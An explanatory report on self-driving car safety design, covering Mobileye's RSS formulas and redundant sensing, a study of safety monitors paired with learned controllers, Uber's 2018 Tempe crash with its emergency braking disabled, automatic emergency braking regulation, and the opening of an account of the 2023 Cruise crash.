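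*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) aims for a car that never causes a crash and leaves room for other people's reasonable mistakes. It doesn't aim for a car that is never in a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the drivers on both sides steer into it, and the only way to avoid that risk is to stay parked. The paper's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is based on the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others, and it defines "reasonable" with numbers.

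Under the five rules of RSS, a car must not hit the vehicle ahead or cut in recklessly. It must give way to a driver who wrongly takes priority, take care where its view is blocked, and avoid any crash it can without causing another. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) describes RSS as a possible check on the car's AI decision-making. In that role, RSS is the checker's specification, so it has to define words like "recklessly" precisely enough for a computer to apply.

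### The following distance

The rule about the vehicle ahead is the easiest to turn into a formula. The smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction is

d = vr·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (vr + ρ·a)²/(2·bmin) − vf²/(2·bmax),

or zero if the result is negative. Here d is the gap in metres, and vr and vf are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The Greek letter ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time, and a is the most that it might accelerate during that time. The rear car commits to braking at bmin or harder afterwards, and bmax is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front.

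The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts because the front car also moves forward while it stops.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it might accelerate at 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The terms come to 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, so the safe gap is about 43 metres.

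If the front car slows and the gap falls below the safe distance, the situation is "dangerous" under RSS, and the rear car must make a "proper response". For the first half-second, it must not accelerate harder than 3 m/s². After that, it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. This moderate braking is enough to avoid a collision because the formula allows for the worst permitted behaviour by both cars.

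The proof works by induction, like the one for Simplex, with the safe distance marking the edge of the recovery region. A crash can happen only after the gap becomes unsafe, and making the proper response from that moment prevents it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if every road user makes the proper response, a result they call "utopia".

The car works out a separate limit on its acceleration for each other vehicle and obeys the strictest, which keeps the calculation manageable. This works only because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, the car could have to accelerate and brake at once.

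*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to verify the part of the model that deals with motion along a lane. The same project compiles the verified model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. This answers one worry about such models, that programmers may introduce mistakes when they turn the mathematics into software.

### Cutting in and hidden road users

RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. It assumes that both cars steer towards each other during the response time and then straighten up, and it requires a small gap to remain between them. A situation is dangerous only when the cars are too close both lengthways and sideways, since a car in the next lane is no threat while it stays there.

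The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Suppose a car in the next lane, 30 metres ahead, drifts across. The two cars were already closer than 43 metres, so the drift made the situation dangerous, and the drifting car has to stop moving sideways. If it keeps coming, the rule about avoidable crashes requires the car behind to brake or steer away, as long as this doesn't break the rules towards anyone else.

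RSS assumes that a person or vehicle may be anywhere the car can't see, but moving no faster than a set limit. Without that limit, a car could never pull out beside a building, because an extremely fast vehicle might be hidden behind it.

### Choosing the parameters

The formula doesn't specify what values to use. If the rear car in the example is set to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the safe gap falls from 43 metres to 24. If every car were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the required gap, a lane would carry about 1,500 cars an hour with the 43-metre gap and 2,500 with the 24-metre gap. With the shorter gap, the car has to brake harder when something goes wrong, which it may be unable to do on ice.

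The braking value for the front car is a judgement about how hard other people's cars might brake. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would lengthen the gap to 68 metres. Weast gives the example of a race car. If designers had to allow for the strongest brakes on any road, every self-driving car would follow a delivery van at the distance needed behind a race car, which would slow traffic and annoy other drivers. The safe distance may also differ between Germany and Italy.

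Mobileye answers the charge that these choices are arbitrary by saying that somebody has to make them and that public authorities should. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017 that regulators should set the parameters. On its safety methodology page, Mobileye compares this to speed limits, through which society already tells drivers which risks it accepts.

This is a good argument for writing the numbers down. A learned driver model also keeps some following distance, but its weights determine that distance, and no regulator can read or change it there. The proof doesn't show which setting is better, however, because it holds for a bmin of 4 or 6 as long as the cars behave as assumed.

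### Blame and harm

The guarantee covers only crashes for which the self-driving car would be responsible, so people can still be hurt in other crashes. Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if it failed to make the proper response. This applies to the front car too, which must not brake harder than bmax while the gap is unsafe.

If the driver in front sees a child run out and brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the front car stops in 20 metres instead of 25. In the worst case that RSS permits, the car behind accelerates for half a second, brakes at only 4 m/s², and hits the front car at about 23 km/h. Under RSS, the driver who braked for the child is responsible, because the rear car obeyed every rule.

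Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example of a crash with no clear culprit. One car follows another at a safe distance. The leading car swerves round a stationary vehicle at the last moment, and the follower has no room to swerve and hits the stationary vehicle. RSS doesn't hold the follower responsible, because it lets the follower assume that the leader was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead. The leader broke the rules but wasn't in the crash. Without the follower's assumption, a car doing 30 metres per second would have to stay at least 45 metres behind every vehicle, even with strong brakes, and motorway drivers often keep much less.

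Mobileye defends such assumptions with the example of a residential street lined with parked cars, where a child on an electric bike could shoot out at any point. To be able to stop for someone who appears 5 metres ahead, a car with a response time of half a second and braking at 8 m/s² could drive at no more than 21 km/h. Humans accept some of this risk so that traffic can move. Mobileye's stated goal for the car's planning is "zero events", which it can reach only because it doesn't count cases where a child moves faster than the assumed limit.

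The company has since added a measure that deals with harm more directly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, set two requirements. The whole system must go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, so that self-driving cars don't add to the harm on the roads. It must also eliminate "unreasonable risk", and the developer must be open about what it counts as unreasonable. They add the second requirement because drunk and distracted drivers lower the human average, making it a lenient standard for a machine.

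The 2017 target was stricter in that it allowed only one crash in a billion hours from causes such as sensing mistakes, but looser in that it counted only crashes that were the car's fault. The 2024 version also shifts some of the decision about reasonable risk to the company that sells the system, which chooses the boundary wherever regulators haven't set one and then discloses its choice.

### Errors that the formula cannot see

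RSS takes the positions and speeds of other vehicles as given. If the car in front is travelling at 15 metres per second but the sensors report 20, the rear car will keep a distance of 43 metres instead of the correct 54. If the sensors miss the car in front entirely, RSS won't calculate a safe distance to it.

Weast replies that many sensing errors don't matter. Failing to detect an object 50 metres off the road doesn't change the proper response. The car can add a margin to its distances in case a measurement is slightly off. If the perception system keeps switching between classifying an object as a bicycle and as a motorcycle, the car can use the more cautious assumptions for both. None of this helps when the car misses a lorry in its own lane. For those errors, Mobileye relies on a second sensing channel.

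Mobileye justifies perception with statistics and planning with a proof because it sees them as different problems. Two people will agree on whether there was a car ahead, so engineers can count perception errors against recorded data. The same two people may not agree on whether the car should have yielded, and recorded data can't show how other drivers would have reacted to a different decision.

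### Two complete pictures of the road

Many developers combine data from cameras, radar and lidar into one model of the surroundings. Weast points out that a system built to rely on all three sensors may not cope when mud covers the camera. Mobileye's alternative, True Redundancy, uses one channel with only cameras and another with only radar and lidar. Each channel has to detect everything relevant and build a full model of the road.

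Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes how the company used two separate fleets of development cars, one for each channel, to show that either channel could drive a car alone. The finished car relies mainly on the camera channel and uses the radar-lidar channel as a safety backup. It runs a separate RSS check on each channel's model of the road. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compares the arrangement to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment.

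Separate sensing channels are attractive because they promise to reduce testing. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, a system that merges its sensor data early would need hundreds of millions of hours of validation data after each software update, while each separate channel needs only tens of thousands.

Weast gives the calculation behind this. Suppose that each channel makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours. If the errors are independent, the chance that both channels err in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars could check the 10,000-hour figure in a few months. Neither channel would have to be very good. Human drivers have an injury crash about once in 50,000 hours, so if every sensing error led to a crash, each channel alone would be five times worse than a person. Together they would be 2,000 times better. (Weast gives this as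 10,000 times, but 100 million divided by 50,000 is 2,000.)

### When both channels fail together

As in the earlier mileage estimate, a small share of common-cause failures removes most of the gain. If 1 per cent of each channel's errors also cause the other channel to fail, the two fail together about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

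Weast considers a car with exactly this failure rate and finds it inadequate. It would be 20 times better than a human driver, but a fleet of a million such cars would have an accident every hour.

When the two channels share some errors, improving both reduces joint failures by less than multiplying their error rates would imply. If each channel improves tenfold, joint failures become a hundred times rarer if the errors are independent, but only ten times rarer if 1 per cent of the errors are still shared. Beyond a certain point, reducing the overlap prevents more joint failures than improving either channel.

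Measuring on the road how often the two channels fail together takes as long as testing the combined system directly. Weast's target is one dangerous error in 10 million hours. Channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours can meet it only if fewer than about one failure in 1,000 is shared. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would have to record roughly 3,000 failures of one channel without the other failing at the same time. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that requires 30 million hours of driving, the same as a direct test. Testing the channels separately therefore saves time only if the evidence for their independence comes from something other than ordinary driving. For example, engineers could concentrate their tests on fog, glare and strange objects, where failures are frequent enough to measure.

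Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not assume perfect independence. Their 2017 design has three subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. Each can make two kinds of serious error: a miss, where it overlooks a danger, and a ghost, where it reports one that isn't there. They suppose that any two subsystems make the same kind of error together at most c times as often as they would by chance. If each subsystem makes each kind of error with probability p or less, the probability that the vote goes wrong is at most

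6·c·p².

The 6 comes from multiplying the three possible pairs of subsystems by the two kinds of error. If p is one in 100,000 and the target is one in a billion, c can be at most about 1.7. If the subsystems share 1 per cent of their errors, c is about 1,000.

Mobileye argues for a small c from how the sensors work. Radar copes well with bad weather, but metal objects can confuse it, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera tends to miss objects, while lidar may detect objects that aren't there because its pulses reflect off droplets. Mobileye adds that lidar readings in fog would make the car drive slowly, so a sudden stop would do little harm. These are plausible reasons to expect fewer shared errors than two cameras would have, but they don't establish a figure like 1.7.

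MacSurfer's *Intel’s Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars*, a copy of a 2018 Ars Technica article, reports several doubts. Koopman praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions openly but found it hard to believe that the sensors would fail as independently as the argument requires, and he wanted to see that independence demonstrated in practice. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Navigant Research, pointed out that the software combining the channels can have its own bugs.

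Two sets of sensors can also share errors unrelated to hardware. Neural networks performing the same recognition task can fail on the same inputs even when developers keep the training data and designs separate. Both channels also pass through the same RSS rules, so if bmax is too low for the car in front, both accept too short a gap.

### Which channel to believe

With two channels, the car needs a rule for disagreements. Braking whenever either channel detects danger protects against misses, but the car also brakes for false alarms from both. With three sensors, this rule makes unnecessary braking three times as likely, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, a report on Shashua's talk at the CES technology show in 2025. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes a similar problem in a related architecture that compares two perception systems, where many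 small, harmless differences can trigger the fallback and stop the car.

Voting solves this for yes-or-no questions, but Mobileye explains in an article on its driving AI that three systems may propose turning left, turning right and going straight, leaving no majority. The company instead uses the familiar division into driver model, checker and fallback, which it calls Primary-Guardian-Fallback. If the Guardian rejects the Primary's path, the car follows the Fallback's.

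In a set of presentation slides, Mobileye states a theorem about this arrangement. If each part fails with a probability of at most ε and the failures are independent, the combined error is of order ε². A bad path requires two failures. Either the Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts its path, or a failure by the Primary or the Guardian causes a switch to the Fallback, which is also wrong. That makes three possible pairs of failures, so the chance of a bad path is at most 3ε². With an ε of one in 10,000, that is three in 100 million. As before, the failures must be independent, and this condition now covers the planning software too.

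Mobileye kept the main elements of its design in 2025 and 2026. The slides present a "Compound AI System" that separates sensing, planning and acting, calculates RSS analytically and relies on redundancy between sensors and between algorithms. Mobileye (2026) reports that in March the certification company TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system for Level 4 driving. That system is the set of procedures the company uses to manage risk, so the recommendation doesn't supply the missing figure for shared failures.

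Operating cars may eventually supply evidence about how the two sensing channels fail. Popa (2026), in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*, reports that the company will run its own service in an American city, competing with some of its customers. The 2018 article had suggested that Mobileye favoured mathematical proof over long road testing partly because it sold parts to carmakers and couldn't expand city by city as a taxi company could. TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* describes the planned cars as using independent sensing systems that continuously validate one another. Every disagreement the cars record would add to the evidence, but the channels won't disagree when both make the same mistake.

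### A better driver in a less safe car

Measuring the parts separately also assumes that a checker's error rate stays the same when the driver model changes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested this assumption in a simulation study, *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (SAFECOMP, 2022).

The researchers used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The controller was a single neural network trained by reinforcement learning to turn sensor data into driving commands. The safety monitor used no machine learning. It had its own lidar, estimated the speed of objects ahead from two successive scans, and braked if the car was about to hit something. They saved the controller at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and left the monitor unchanged.

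Each controller drove the same 2,400 scenarios, made up of 150 routes at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each. The controller first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the trip and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Without the replay, an early false alarm could have slowed the car and kept it from meeting the hazard. The replay also meant that the monitor could prevent crashes in this experiment but could not cause any.

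The results for the lightest traffic were as follows.

| Controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Without the monitor, C5 crashed 42 per cent less often than C2, but with it, C5 crashed slightly more often. The same reversal occurred at all four traffic levels. It was largest with twice as many vehicles on the road, when C5 had 26 per cent fewer crashes than C2 without the monitor and 18 per cent more with it.

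Over 1,000 kilometres in the lightest traffic, for example, C2 would have crashed 500 times, and the monitor prevented 380 of those crashes, leaving 120. C5 would have crashed 290 times, but the monitor prevented 165 of those, leaving 125. C5's extra training removed about 210 crashes, but in effect it taught the controller to handle situations that the monitor could already deal with.

An engineer who measured the monitor with C2 and assumed it would perform the same with C5 would have expected 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all traffic levels. The actual figure was 0.174, making the estimate 39 per cent too low. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must test the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned part. That takes far more work than testing each separately, and it removes much of the saving in effort that makes the division attractive.

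The study doesn't show how often this would happen in real cars. The researchers deliberately trained its controllers so poorly that even the best crashed every few kilometres, so that there would be enough crashes to count. They present the result as proof that the effect exists and warn against treating the numbers as typical. Training also helped overall, since C5 was much safer than C1 when both had the monitor. Still, the example is enough to defeat any safety case that assumes a constant checker error rate. The earlier mileage estimate relied on testing the checker on about 3,000 dangerous paths, and it holds only if those paths resemble the dangerous ones that the current driver model proposes.

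The result is consistent with the Simplex proof, which assumes that the checker catches every dangerous command, so safety doesn't depend on which commands a new controller tends to issue. The City monitor missed between a quarter and nearly half of the crashes, so a change in which commands the controller tends to issue can greatly affect safety.

*SafetyNet* (2021) reports a different pattern with a stronger checker, a fallback layer that examines each path proposed by a learned planner. The layer replaces paths that, for example, leave the drivable surface or would touch another road user's predicted position. In simulation, it reduced collisions by 95 per cent and kept them close to zero at both early and late stages of the planner's training. The car also drove more timidly, with 29.5 per cent more of what the researchers classed as passive behaviour.

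## Uber in Tempe, 2018: the separate emergency brake was switched off

All these results depend on the checker being switched on. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with its factory-fitted emergency brake disabled. It hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

The car was a Volvo XC90 with automatic emergency braking (AEB), a narrow function that brakes when a collision is imminent, whatever the rest of the system is doing. Uber had added its own automated driving system, with a roof lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Volvo's AEB was off whenever Uber's system was driving, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report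 of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

### The last six seconds

Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 metres away. The car was travelling at 71 km/h and could have stopped in about 22 metres by braking hard on that road. But for the next four seconds, the software kept changing its classification of her.

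| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary |
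| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software used these labels to predict how objects would move, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation. It gave each recognised type of object a likely goal, so it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. The software also used an object's earlier positions but discarded them whenever the label changed, so each time it relabelled Herzberg, it treated her as an object that had only just appeared.

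The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Its designers hadn't accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. But the system tracked her the whole time, and regardless of how it classified her, two of her positions a second apart would have shown that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane.

At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path, so that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

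### A one-second pause before braking

Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, a step called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the car did not alert them when the pause began. Uber told investigators it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

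After the one-second delay, the car braked up to the two limits if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. An emergency by definition needed more braking than the limits allowed, so after the delay the car would brake hard only if the danger had eased in the meantime.

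Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. Stopping in that distance would have required average braking of about 8.4 m/s². Tempe police calculated that the car could average about 9 m/s² on that road, so the brakes could barely have stopped it in time, ignoring their response time, but Uber's limits didn't allow braking that hard. The 5 m/s³ limit on how fast braking could build up was especially restrictive, because the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s² and had only 1.2 seconds left. Even immediate braking within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h.

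Instead, the car covered about 19 of the 22 metres during the pause. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator turned the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published two months after the crash, gives a somewhat different account. It puts the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the recognition of an emergency at 1.3 seconds. It also states that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control and that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report corrects both points.

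### Why Volvo's brake was off

Uber and Volvo gave investigators two reasons for disabling the AEB. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so either system might misread the other's signals. Volvo also hadn't designed the brake module to choose between braking commands if Uber's software and the AEB both sent them at once.

Uber restricted emergency braking in its own software because it feared erratic braking. The NTSB does not list that fear among the reasons for switching off Volvo's system.

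A design with a driver model and a checker prevents the conflict over brake commands by routing every command through the checker. In Tempe, Uber avoided the conflict by switching off the checker, so the car had a separate emergency brake only when a person was driving, not when the experimental software was.

Even without the pause, Uber's own emergency function was not a substitute for Volvo's AEB, which had its own radar and camera. Uber's function relied on the same object labels and predictions as the planner, so the mistake that kept the planner from slowing down also kept the emergency function from reacting until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

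### The operator as the last safeguard

With the AEB off and its own software's braking restricted, Uber relied on the operator to notice the software's mistakes and take over. She was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding.

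The NTSB report named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but it also described why the job makes inattention likely. People are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and they get worse at it as the automation becomes more reliable. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both tasks to one person, with a tablet for the notes, which allowed it to run more cars.

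Uber also had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom reviewed the video. In the eleven months to February 2018, these reviews caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Nobody appears to have checked this operator's videos before the crash.

### What Volvo's system might have done

After the crash, Volvo simulated how its standard system would have responded. It varied Herzberg's walking speed and angle to produce 20 versions of the crossing. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did nothing, the car would have avoided her in 17 versions, because slowing down would have given her time to walk clear. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 16 km/h.

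Volvo's automatic emergency braking would have reacted only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The main difference is that Volvo's system would have braked at once.

Volvo produced the simulation and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. It rated the pedestrian function for speeds up to about 69 km/h, roughly the car's speed at that moment, so the crash was near the system's limit. Independent tests give the simulation's result some support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with the same car model and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. In tests by Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, a related Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult dummy at up to 60 km/h.

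The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection by disabling Volvo's warning and braking systems "without replacing their full capabilities". It also criticised the design that ruled out hard braking when a crash was unavoidable, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing causes. Disabling the automatic emergency braking broke no federal safety standard, because none required it.

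### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash, with Volvo's AEB active. It had resolved both of the original obstacles by moving its own radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority.

The company also removed action suppression and let the car brake hard even if that would only soften an impact. It raised the limit from 5 to 20 m/s³ on how fast braking could build up, which cuts the time to reach 7 m/s² from 1.4 seconds to 0.35. With that change alone and no pause before braking, the car in Tempe would have hit Herzberg at roughly 37 km/h instead of 63.

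The larger improvement was in prediction. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through this software, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

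### How automatic emergency braking decides

AEB is usually a checker on a human driver. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes its three functions. The system first warns the driver. If the driver doesn't respond, it applies the brakes, and if the driver brakes too gently, it adds braking force.

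The decision depends mainly on the time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. For a stationary obstacle, a car travelling at speed v and able to brake at a must start braking when the time to collision is at least

v/(2a).

A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 9 m/s² must start braking at least 0.77 seconds before it would reach an obstacle to avoid hitting it. If the system waits until 0.5 seconds before, the car hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h.

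If AEB braked early enough to prevent every collision, it would brake in many situations where the driver was about to avoid the obstacle anyway. Moving two metres sideways at 4 m/s² takes one second, regardless of the car's forward speed. At 50 km/h, AEB can wait until it is too late to swerve and still stop the car. At 100 km/h, it must brake at least 1.54 seconds before the collision, when the driver could still steer round the obstacle. The last moment to brake and the last moment to swerve coincide at about 65 km/h, and delays in the sensors and brakes lower that speed.

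Pedestrians are harder still, because someone walking towards the kerb may stop within a single step. A system that has to decide a second or more in advance will therefore sometimes brake for someone who would not have entered the road. Waiting for certainty reduces these false alarms but leaves less time to brake for people who do step out.

### The effect on crashes

The largest study of AEB comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. MITRE's *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* describes how researchers matched manufacturers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports on 21.2 million crashes. According to Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes*, the data covered 168 models and 16 states, and the analysis included 2.1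 million of the crashes.

MITRE (2025), the non-profit organisation that runs the partnership, reports that AEB reduced crashes into the back of another vehicle by 49 per cent. The reduction was 46 per cent for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 per cent for 2021 to 2023. Drivers were not randomly assigned AEB, so differences between buyers of cars with and without it could explain some of the effect. But the result is close to an earlier estimate of 50 per cent from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. MITRE also reports that a later study by the partnership found significant reductions in crashes with injuries.

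The evidence for pedestrians is weaker. Pedestrian AEB reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with people outside vehicles, including cyclists and wheelchair users, by only 9 per cent. The insurance institute had estimated a reduction of 25 to 27 per cent for pedestrians alone. Both figures are averages over many kinds of crash, so they don't contradict Volvo's result for one crossing, but they are a reason for caution about a simulation with perfect sensors. Darkness is a large part of the problem, since 77 per cent of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark.

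### A federal standard, still in dispute

In 2016, twenty carmakers promised to make low-speed AEB standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022, and about 90 per cent of new light vehicles built that year had some form of it. The promise covered only speeds up to 40 km/h, but the vast majority of deaths occur in faster crashes. NHTSA therefore issued a binding standard in 2024, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which it expects to save at least 362 lives a year.

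Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, summarise the main requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must brake automatically for vehicles at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). The pedestrian limit is also the speed limit on the road where Herzberg died. NHTSA's original proposal also included two tests for false alarms, in which the car must not brake hard without a reason.

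The carmakers' trade association asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard, but in November 2024 the agency left it largely unchanged. The association's president said the standard would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" and do little for safety. The association challenged it in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving major carmakers' deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Despite the title, the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final rule. NHTSA is also asking for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking. Perez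 (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a road-safety group that calls the delay unnecessary, and "particularly confounding" while the government is speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars.

### Why developers weaken their own checkers

Developers are tempted to weaken a checker partly because they see its false alarms far more often than the accidents it prevents. Uber's cars had driven the 18-kilometre test loop in Tempe about 50,000 times, or some 900,000 kilometres. If an unrestricted emergency brake had given one false alarm every 1,000 kilometres, a figure invented for illustration, the cars would have made about 900 needless hard stops on that route alone. Those stops would have been uncomfortable, slowed the testing and sometimes been dangerous. In 25 of the 37 crashes and other incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous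 mode before Herzberg's death, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB doesn't say that hard braking caused these collisions, but they would make developers wary of sudden stops.

Action suppression is a clear example of this pressure. The disabled AEB is a less direct one, because switching it off was easier than redesigning the radars and the brake module. In both cases, the checker interfered with the system Uber was developing, and the company changed the checker.

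Switching off a checker can also remove the evidence for turning it back on. Volvo's assistance functions were disabled on the crash trip, so the module that records their activity logged nothing about them. If the same was true of Uber's other trips, Uber had no record of how often Volvo's AEB would have braked, correctly or for no reason. Uber might have obtained that record by running the AEB disconnected from the brakes, once the radars no longer interfered with each other.

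It also matters who decides whether to weaken a checker. A team independent of development and testing can still agree to it, but has less to gain from a smoother test drive. At the time of the crash, Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations was also its safety manager. After the crash, the division set up a separate safety department and made the teams responsible for operational safety and training independent of development and testing.

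The more lasting remedy is to reduce false alarms. Uber shortened the one-second pause in stages, checking the effect each time, and then removed it. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At that speed, a car braking at 9 m/s² can start braking 0.62 seconds before a collision and still stop. At the 72 km/h allowed in Tempe, it has to start braking 1.11 seconds before, when it is much harder to tell whether a person will step into its path.

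## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: the fallback manoeuvre caused harm

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a robotaxi's safety function made a pedestrian's injuries worse. Unlike the system that might have saved the pedestrian in Tempe, which Uber had switched off, this function was on and followed its programming. The robotaxi, which belonged to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its lane. It stopped with her underneath, then pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

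Cruise (2024) released a law firm's report on the crash together with a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both documents and advised readers to assume that they show Cruise in the best possible light.

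### From the crosswalk to the final stop

The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, the woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

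| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk; the robotaxi is travelling at 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; the robotaxi has sped up to 22 km/h |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres in front of the robotaxi |
| −0.41 | The robotaxi's "collision checker" predicts a crash |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends braking and steering commands, at 31 km/h |
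| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching 12 km/h |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

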